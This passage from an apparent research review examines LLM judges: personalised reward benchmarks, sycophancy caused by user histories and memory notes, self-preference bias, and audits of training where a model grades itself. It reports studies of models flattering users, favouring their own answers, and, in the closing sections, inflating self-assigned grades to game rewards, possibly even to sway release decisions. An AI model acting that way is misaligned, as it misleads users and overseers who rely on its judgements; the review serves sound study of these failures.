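One easy dataset, made up of Reddit posts, raises that average. GPT-4 scored 94.6% on it because one of the two responses openly reflects the description of the person. If the person enjoys the outdoors, for example, the choice might be between loving hiking and preferring films at home. GPT-4 scored 72.8% on PRISM, which records how 1,500 people in 75 countries rated chatbot conversations, 63.5% on answers to American opinion surveys, and 59.1% on reactions to news articles. Its average on these three is 65%.

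Dong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to persona sparsity, their term for the fact that a user's description often lacks the relevant information. A judge that knows someone is a doctor, for instance, can infer little about their favourite drink. The researchers therefore also asked the judges to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4's certainty was high, it was right 91% of the time on PRISM and 80% on the surveys, compared with 70% and 60% otherwise. But only 12% of its PRISM verdicts and 16% of its survey verdicts had high certainty, so a training program that kept only those would discard about six pairs in seven. GPT-3.5's stated certainty did not help to identify its correct verdicts on the surveys.

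People guessed a stranger's views about as accurately as GPT-4 did. On 300 survey questions, the majority choice of three crowd workers matched the real respondent's answer 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4's choice matched it 62.3% of the time. Newer models may infer more from a short description than GPT-4 did. The crowd workers' errors weaken the human checks in the personalisation experiments, where annotators stood in for users.

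### Judging for invented users

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test, *PersonaFeedback*, with 8,298 pairs of answers, but all its labels are third-person. They expanded 20 real profiles into 1,700 fictional ones and used 200 of these in the test. Nine annotators pretended to be the user and picked the answer that was more helpful and fitted the profile better.

Easy pairs contrast a well-fitted answer with a general or badly matched one. Medium and hard pairs have answers that are more alike, and Tao and colleagues separated them by how much the annotators agreed. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Medium pairs have a kappa above 0.6, and hard pairs have a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. Tao and colleagues dropped pairs with less agreement. The table shows how often judges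 chose the same answer as the annotators on questions written for a particular user.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| o3-mini | 91.8% | 77.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.7% | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 63.4% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 59.8% | 53.2% |

Models trained for long reasoning did no better than ordinary chat models. Qwen2.5-7B, the policy in several of the personalisation experiments, would judge its own answers poorly when the differences between them were subtle.

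Length may partly explain the scores on easy pairs. Tao and colleagues had a separate reward model rate the answers for verbosity, and found that the annotators had chosen the wordier answer in 84% of easy pairs but only 61% of hard ones. The scores on hard pairs may instead be too low, because the annotators were divided on them and a judge that disagreed with the majority may not have been wrong. There was no real user to ask which answer they preferred.

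### Judging from users' stated needs

The labels in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) are based more directly on what users said they needed. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from LaMP-QA, the dataset Salemi and Zamani used for training with critiques. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows a rubric drawn from the user's explanation and one that deliberately avoids it. No user saw either answer, but five annotators rated the answers against the rubric, giving averages of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for the first kind and about 1.5 for the second.

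Ma and colleagues divide the questions by topic, not difficulty. In the main test, judges saw the question and the answers but no information about the user. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 67% and 74%. These scores are well above chance because many personal requirements are things most readers would want. The rejected answers were also generally slightly worse, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

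With the rubric in its prompt, Gemini was right 98–99% of the time. It could easily tell whether an answer met a list of needs, so the hard part is working out what those needs are. Giving general reward models the user's raw history made them less accurate than giving them nothing. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to predict the rubric from the history. Its predictions restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the score without user information. Similarly, Tao and colleagues found that a written profile helped their judges, but retrieved pieces of the user's past activity were mostly no better than no information.

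### Whether benchmark scores predict better answers

A judge with a high score should also produce a better policy when its verdicts are used for training, but Tao and colleagues did not test this. They trained small reward models on 10,000 pairs, each with one answer written for the profile and one written without it, and tested them only on *PersonaFeedback*. Adding these pairs to general training data raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on user-specific questions from 33.6% to 85.9% for easy pairs, which closely resemble the training pairs, but only from 54.7% to 57.1% for hard pairs.

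Ma and colleagues used six reward models to improve the answers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and in the other it supplied the reward for PPO training. They ranked the reward models by the quality of the resulting answers and compared this ranking with the one from the benchmark. The correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

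Two earlier benchmarks did worse, but these correlations are still weak evidence. With only six models, a random order would reach correlations this high between a quarter and a third of the time. Ma and colleagues call the rankings statistically robust because each model's accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs per topic, but that doesn't make up for the small number of models. The least accurate reward model on the benchmark produced the second-best policy in both tests. PPO with another reward model, InternLM2-20B, lowered the policy's average rubric score from 0.14 to 0.08. The PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the policy may have exploited flaws in the reward model that the benchmark doesn't measure.

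Neither benchmark tests whether a judge would choose a false answer that suits the user over a true one that doesn't. Tao and colleagues removed purely factual questions, and annotators rated both kinds of answer in *Personalized RewardBench* as largely accurate.

### When a user's history makes a right answer wrong

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, study factual errors that appear only when a model has information about the user. They call such an error a personalisation-induced hallucination and define it as

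$$H(x,u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}(x,u) \neq y^{*} \text{ and } \hat{y}(x) = y^{*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $u$ is the information about the user, $y^{*}$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most probable answer. Suppose the journalist has had many conversations with the model about The Stone Roses. If the model answers the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" when it can't see those conversations and "The Stone Roses" when it can, then $H$ is 1. If it gives the wrong answer in both cases, $H$ is 0, because the history didn't cause the error.

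Their benchmark, PFQABench, has 1,000 questions, two for each of 500 users with long chat histories. One is a personal question that can be answered only from the history, and the other is a factual question for which the history should make no difference. The factual questions require combining facts about several people or things. For each user, a program searched for factual questions that resembled the user's past conversations, ranked them by how often and how closely they matched, and kept the top 100, from which Sun and colleagues sampled one. The benchmark therefore shows what happens when a question is easily confused with the user's history, but not how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

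The study tested three open models with four ways of supplying the history, such as retrieving relevant conversations or summarising them in a profile. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. The main results don't include the same models without any history, so these figures alone don't show how much the history reduced accuracy. One prompt also includes an instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", but that history doesn't contain the answer. A model that followed the instruction and replied that it couldn't find the answer would be marked wrong, although it had made no false claim.

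Other evidence in the study does suggest that the history itself was harmful. When Sun and colleagues included more of it in the prompt, all three models became less factually accurate. Their proposed fix, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, also restored most of the correct answers without retraining. It changes the model's internal activations at one layer, chosen because the history strongly affects the probability of the correct answer there. A small classifier estimates the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer. If the risk is high, the program subtracts the change in activations that the history caused. If the risk is low, it makes a small adjustment towards or away from using the history. The table gives the results when the history came from retrieved conversations.

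| Model | Factual questions, before repair | After | Personal questions, before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 80.4% | 35.6% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 79.2% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0% | 80.0% | 38.8% | 36.0% |

The test may be unusually easy for the classifier, because the factual and personal questions come from different datasets and the classifier could succeed by recognising which kind it has been given. That would still be useful, but it wouldn't help with a question that needs both general facts and the user's history. The repair also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't usually give to outside users.

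### The simulated learners

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a personalised model would pass its errors on to someone learning from it. Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, each played a curious middle-school student. Four larger models played the teacher, with or without a user's history. The researchers removed questions that the student could already answer and sampled 100 of the rest. The student asked follow-up questions until it reported that it understood, then gave a final answer based on the conversation.

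Simulated students with personalised teachers ended up 10.5% less accurate on average. With the repair, accuracy rose by 7.0% on average. These students had to answer from the conversation alone, whereas a person might notice that an answer sounds wrong, remember something that contradicts it or look it up elsewhere.

The two teachers' prompts also differed in more than the chat history. The ordinary teacher had instructions to give a detailed, step-by-step explanation suitable for a beginner, while the personalised teacher had instructions to give a concise answer based on the chat history. Some or all of the difference in results could come from those instructions.

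### How large the loss is with a proper baseline

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a stated user preference. Adding the preference made 5% of GPT-4.1's previously correct answers wrong, compared with 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. This measure, which is close to Sun and colleagues' definition, leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right, so the net loss was smaller. Some errors had causes other than deference to the user. For example, a preference for short answers sometimes led a model to skip reasoning steps.

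Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that adding a profile had a smaller effect on accuracy, lowering scores by at most 4.3% on tests of maths, common sense and academic knowledge. The same profiles had a much larger effect on questions where the user had a preference or an opinion. GPT-5.4's score for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, fell from 76.2 to 10.3 out of 100. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the responses they examined switched sides.

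These results are consistent if the loss of accuracy from personalising depends on what the user's history contains. A profile unrelated to a maths problem reduces accuracy only slightly, but one that resembles the question or favours a particular answer can reduce it a lot.

The effect on opinions also appears with real users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 people and used them to personalise advice. Giving the models a memory profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The test covered personal advice, which has no answer key.

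### Mistaken beliefs in stored memories

Many assistants store short notes about old conversations instead of rereading them. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on the same subject. The model saw either the full conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the one the user's belief implied.

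| Information in the prompt | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (question asked again) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from a memory system | 2.6–3.7% | 18.1–41.2% |

The increase was small for scientific facts. On the moral questions, which came from a dataset that excludes controversial norms, the notes did much more damage than the conversations they summarised. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the notes leave out. For example, if the journalist once claimed that The Stone Roses played their first concert at the Boardwalk, and the model replied that it was Oasis, a memory system may store the claim without the correction.

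Notes were just as influential when the user had been right, correcting 38–43% of the model's wrong answers on science questions and 72–87% on moral questions. Ignoring what users have said would therefore prevent useful corrections as well as errors.

### A judge that has read the same history

All these studies measure the answers a model writes. In training, a judge also has to read the user's history to decide whether an answer suits that user. If the history can lead a model to write a false answer, it may also lead a judge to accept that answer, especially when the same model does both. The experiments above don't test this inference.

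Suppose that, given only the question, the judge assigns a P(True) of 0.8 to "Oasis" and 0.4 to "The Stone Roses". If the prompt also included the journalist's mistaken claim, the score for "The Stone Roses" might rise to 0.9, and DPO would then train the model to repeat the mistake. Checking for agreement among samples would not prevent this, because every sample would come from a prompt with the same history. Across many users, agreeing with whatever the history contains could reliably earn reward, creating a systematic bias.

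Research on judges in other settings makes this plausible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes reward models that learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could gather their own evidence. In one example, a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the program after reading a false note presented as an expert's assessment. A user's old remark might carry less weight than such a note.

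If users labelled the answers themselves, nobody else would have to guess their preferences, but the journalist may well prefer a reply that confirms a mistaken belief. Training on users' approval can push a model towards flattery, a problem that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### Scoring truth without the profile

One precaution is to give the judge two separate prompts. In the first, the judge receives the question and the answer's factual claims, but nothing about the user, and assesses whether the claims are true. In the second, it receives the user's profile and assesses only how well the answer suits the user.

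If the program averages the scores for truth and fit, it can choose a false answer. Suppose "Oasis" scores 0.8 for truth and 0.4 for fit, while a reply that agrees with the journalist about The Stone Roses scores 0.4 and 0.9. The averages are 0.60 and 0.65, so the program picks the false reply. If it first rejects any answer with a truth score below 0.5, fit can only decide between answers that have passed. But a fixed threshold works only if P(True) is well calibrated.

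The closest tested method separates accuracy from personalisation when writing answers, not when judging them. Okite and colleagues had one model answer without seeing the user's preferences and another adapt the answer to them. This lowered the share of answers that were wrong or ignored the preference from 9.0% to 6.5% for Llama 3 70B and from 26.1% to 18.9% for Mixtral-8x7B. Separation doesn't prevent every failure, since the second model can introduce an error while adapting the answer or fail to adapt it properly.

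Asking a model to decide whether the profile is relevant seems less reliable. When Wang and colleagues had models do this before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant personal remarks rose from 21.5 to 81.0. Its score for avoiding sycophancy towards the user's opinions rose only from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 55.1 when it had no information about the user.

Hiding the profile from the truth judge doesn't remove misconceptions the model already had, and it can't be done for every question. Whether a painkiller is safe for someone may depend on what other medicines they take, so a judge that knows nothing about the user can't check the answer. For such questions, the program would have to give the judge the relevant facts about the user but not the user's beliefs about the answer. These are hard to separate when a memory system stores both as short notes. Bensal and colleagues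 reduced sycophancy by storing the assistant's replies too, or by summarising the whole conversation, so that a user's mistaken claim is more likely to be kept together with its correction.

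## Tests for bias towards a model's own answers

Even when the user's history is hidden, a judge may score an answer higher because it wrote that answer itself. This tendency, called self-preference bias, is hard to measure because a model that favours its own answers may simply write better ones.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A, acting as judge, picks its own answer 70 times. Whether that is bias depends on how often A's answer really was better.

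| A's answer really is better | A picks its own answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 55 times | 70 times | +15 points |
| 70 times | 70 times | 0 |
| 80 times | 70 times | −10 points |

A simple test measures only the middle column. Researchers fill in the first column using questions with known answers, or quality scores from people or other models. They can also avoid the problem by showing the judge the same text labelled with different authors.

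### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with those of the other models and of people, with the sources hidden. When two models judged the same pair of summaries, one written by each, the probabilities they gave to their own added up to more than 1 on average. If both had judged only by a shared standard of quality, the probabilities would have added up to exactly 1, such as 0.6 from one model and 0.4 from the other.

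GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. Training on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at this above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them, though Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary, and on one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever summary carried their own label.

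That study had no human ratings of quality to compare with. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models, and three of the others undervalued their own answers. The figure may be too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 cases, and individual votes are noisy, so GPT-4's answer may have been better in some of the 278 cases where it lost.

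Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict each successive word. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about equally strong for their own answers and for others'. On this account, a model favours its own answers because they are the most predictable to it. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so they couldn't test the explanation on it.

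### Comparing a judge with independent judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to estimate how good the answers were. Their measure, the DBG score, is

$$\text{DBG} = \text{win rate the judge gives its own answers} - \text{win rate the three models give them}$$

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the three models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which gives no sign of bias towards its own answers. The three models are a useful but imperfect standard, as they agreed with human annotators on 74 of the 100 pairs of answers checked.

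Small models scored much higher than large ones. When Qwen2.5 models judged their own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, the version with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and the version with 14 billion scored 2.1. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones also gets a high score if its own answers are poor. If the small model had the better answer in 5% of the comparisons and chose at random, it would score 45 points without favouring itself.

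Chen, Wang and colleagues found no sign that post-training generally makes the bias worse. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points before its developer's post-training and 0.2 after. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1 and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1, whereas the developers' own post-trained versions scored 6.1 and 7.6 respectively. Shared training data probably makes the models' answers and standards more alike, so each judge has less of its own style to favour, but this needn't make either judge more accurate.

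Another attempt to reduce the bias used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge compared them. An "attractive" style lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.7 points to 7.2, and a humorous style lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for part of the bias. The rest may come from the content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

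When the correct answers are known, researchers can separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models as judges on maths, factual questions and programming. In maths, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. Smaller models generally chose their own wrong answers less often.

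This is compatible with the finding that large models are less biased, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a large model is wrong and its rival right on 10, and the large model still chooses its own answer on 9 of them. A small model is wrong and its rival right on 50, and it chooses its own answer on 25. The large model makes fewer bad judgements overall, but it recognises a smaller share of its mistakes.

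Another explanation is that questions a model gets wrong are also hard for it to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On factual questions where Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the model it was compared with was right, it gave its own answer an average 62% probability of being better. When the wrong answer came from a different model, the average was about 43%. Only the 19-point difference can count as self-preference, and it is based on just 50 questions.

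Across 37,448 comparisons, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared in this way. The effect reversed in a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. Larger Qwen models still showed a clear bias towards their own answers on several tasks.

For training, the 62% matters more than the 19 points, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether the judge chooses it out of uncertainty or favouritism. Having the judge reason before giving its verdict may help with both. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially judges trained for long reasoning. In Roytburg and colleagues' stricter comparison, the benefit was inconsistent, and reasoning sometimes increased self-preference in the Qwen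 models.

### Changing only the label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having models choose ready-made sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each ingredient was a sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 selections. The models' choices differed enough for a simple classifier to identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

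In the blind test, all ten models rated every selection from 1 to 7 on four qualities, without being told its source. Seven rated their own selections higher on average than the others. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and one of the two Qwen models rated their own selections clearly lower.

Chae and colleagues then estimated self-preference after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. They did this with all ten judges, and again without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which hardly distinguished between selections. For every quality, at least 81% of these two judges' ratings fell on two neighbouring scores.

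| Quality | Self-preference, all ten judges | Without the two weak judges |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Dimensionality (how far the ingredients depend on one another) | +0.32 | +0.04 |
| Coherence | +0.28 | +0.04 |
| Tellability (whether the story is worth telling) | +0.28 | +0.07 |
| Average of the four | +0.18 | 0.00 |

The positive effects almost disappeared, and none of those that remained was statistically significant. A weak judge can produce such an effect without favouring its own selections. If other judges rate its selections a point below average and it gives everything the same score, it appears to overrate its own selections by a point.

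Dropping judges can also distort a result, so Chae and colleagues ran a second analysis that kept all ten and let the size of the effect vary between judges. They found no significant self-preference on any quality. But the judges differed widely, so an average near zero doesn't mean each one was unbiased.

For the labelled test, Chae and colleagues gave each judge 40 pairs, each made up of one of the judge's own selections and another model's selection that the judge had rated almost equally in the blind test. The judge rated each selection three times with the label "your own selection" and three times with it attributed to "another language model". The table gives the average ratings.

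| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.43 points, while the actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the self-label than under the other-label. Compared with their blind ratings, six judges gave higher ratings under the self-label and lower ratings under the other-label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under the self-label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the other-label. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower ratings under both labels, but the drop was larger under the other-label. Averaged over the ten judges, the bias came more from lowering ratings under the other-label (by about 0.28 points) than from raising them under the self-label (by about 0.15).

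The same models also judged research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a common style. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it evidently doesn't just make the judge more generous. Neither task had correct answers, so these results don't show whether the label would make a judge accept a false statement.

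### A model's own name and maker

A judge may also favour things associated with the model, such as its name or the company that made it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested this with a word game. The model received a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war", and had to write one of two model names after each. In OpenAI's web interface, GPT-4o paired its own name with good words and its rival's name with bad words for 90% of the words when the rival was Claude, and 98% when it was Gemini.

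Through the API, where no hidden instruction identified the model as ChatGPT, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, close to chance. Adding a line that identified it as ChatGPT restored the preference. When the line instead identified it as Gemini or Claude, the model favoured that rival's name for more than 99% of the words. The results for company names followed the same pattern.

The assigned identity also affected advice. When GPT-4o was identified as ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot that ran on GPT at 4.77 for safety on a seven-point scale, and one that ran on Gemini at 4.61. When it was identified as Gemini, it rated the GPT chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini chatbot at 5.12. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons of job candidates and products. Instructions to be neutral made little difference.

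The "extreme" results come mainly from the word game, and the differences in advice were often less than a quarter of a point. No model judged an answer it had written, so the experiments don't measure how a model would score its own claims about the Boardwalk. They suggest that naming the model in a judge's system prompt can bias its judgements, especially if the answer mentions an AI company or product.

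### Why the results conflict

Blind judging eliminated self-preference in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but not in a test with real medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. (This slightly exaggerates the bias. Each judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down, and correcting for that gives about 1.07.)

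The difference most likely arose because the medical answers contained the models' own wording and judgements, while the story selections contained only ready-made sentences. A model that judges a certain drug to be the best treatment will recommend it and then give credit to answers that recommend it. This could be a bias or an honest mistake, but comparison with other models can't show whether the model's judgement about the drug is correct, and Ansari and colleagues had no doctors rank the answers.

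Findings on the effect of labels also conflict. Revealing the models' names in the medical test slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 positions. Chae and colleagues' labels distinguished only between the judge and "another language model", whereas with real names a judge might also rank a famous rival higher because of its reputation. *UDA* (2025) reports that revealing names reduced self-preference in large models but increased it in small ones.

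Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four model families. Each judge compared answers from other models in its own family with answers from the other families. The usual method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for others. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had none, largely because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gave both families a bias of 7.6 points.

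That method misses any bias that all the judges share. *M-GATE* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own test, which found a small self-preference effect, concentrated in one of three judges. Shared bias can be much larger than self-preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. On average, a model chose its own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

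All these tests use a fixed set of answers, so they don't show whether a bias grows when the verdicts become a reward and the model changes its answers to get more of it. A judge's preference for its own answers over other models' may not matter in basic self-training, where every candidate comes from the same model and an equal bonus for each would cancel out. A preference for familiar wording would not cancel out, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others.

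### Blind judging and outside judges

The easiest precaution is to remove the labels, as in Kadavath and colleagues' True/False prompt. Self-critique prompts often ask a model to find faults in "your answer", and Chae and colleagues warn that this kind of wording may distort the verdict. Blind judging can't remove familiar wording or shared beliefs, as the medical test shows. Rewriting the answers in a common style makes the wording less familiar, but it requires another model call and could introduce errors.

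Using a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference. A different model from the same family is a poorer substitute. Awuni and colleagues found a bias of 3.4 to 8.4 points even though no judge was given its own answers. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge per word, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. This supports the familiarity explanation but leaves part of the bias unexplained. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging alone, but notes that overlapping training data may cause the bias to persist across families.

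Wataoka and colleagues propose a panel of judges that gives less weight to any judge for which an answer is unusually predictable, though they did not test it. Ansari and colleagues also recommend panels, with judges from several model families. A panel can dilute one judge's preference for its own answers, but it can't remove a mistake that all its members share.

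## Audits of training in which the model grades itself

Researchers train a model on its own grades and compare those grades with an outside check not used in training, to see whether the model's grading mistakes grow when they are rewarded. If the grades rise but the share of right answers doesn't, the model has learned to get higher grades without becoming more accurate.

### A model that sets its own reward

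Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the most direct arrangement, where the model writes an answer, gives it a grade from 0 to 1, and receives that grade as its reward. (Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They compared three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
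|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

The last two use the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from tying the grade to the reward.

The Selfgrade condition should fail because the model maximises its reward by always grading itself 1. Suppose it honestly grades "Oasis" at 0.8 and "The Stone Roses" at 0.4. It would receive those grades as rewards, but it could receive 1 for either answer by writing a grade of 1. If honest grading receives at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1, always writing 1 gains at least $1 - r$ per answer on average. Later rewards can't make up for the honest model's loss, because none can exceed 1. Once every grade is 1, every answer receives the same reward, so training no longer favours "Oasis" over "The Stone Roses".

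The argument describes the best policy but doesn't establish whether training will find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds each on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition, while its ROUGE score was about 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the Control condition. Its grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. On film reviews, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was about 0.20. In the Honest condition, the gap was close to zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the sums right,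 so a model can inflate its grades and still learn the task.

The 0.55 is a poor measure of overconfidence. Two good summaries of the same article may share few words, so a fair quality grade could be well above the ROUGE score. The 0.37 difference between the conditions is more informative, though it probably reflects worse summaries as well as higher grades.

The reward was also unusually easy to raise, because Africa and Ting trained the model on the text of its grade as well as its answer. The model could raise the reward just by becoming more likely to write a high grade. Methods such as that of Yuan and colleagues use the grades to choose between answers and don't reward the model for writing high grades, so the model has to produce answers that the judge grades highly.

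If the grade doesn't affect the reward, as in the Honest condition, training gives the model no incentive to inflate it, but the grade is also no longer a training signal. Africa and Ting warn that a model that can work out how people use its grades might still inflate them, for example to influence a decision about its release. Their experiments don't test this.

### Rising acceptance and flat accuracy

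Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, audited the more common arrangement, where the judge's verdicts select the training data. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each round ran as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1 without an answer key. A score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
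3. A program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same problem.
4. DPO trains the policy on these pairs.

A program compared the policy's final answers to 1,319 test problems with the true answers, which never appeared in a prompt or affected the training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20.

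The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $e$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, which is the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-m$ of the right answers and a share $e$ of the wrong ones, so

$$\text{acceptance} = a(1-m) + (1-a)\,e$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives

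$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,e - a\,m$$

| | Accuracy $a$ | False-positive rate $e$ | False-negative rate $m$ | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | 0.651 | 0.036 | 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507 |
| After training | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.723 − 0.007 = 0.716 |

The measured gap after training was 0.735. The formula gives slightly less because the error rates in the table come from the mildest of the three runs, while the measured gap is the average of all three.

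More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training. The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers, and training on its verdicts raised this to 91%. The difference between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points to 6.

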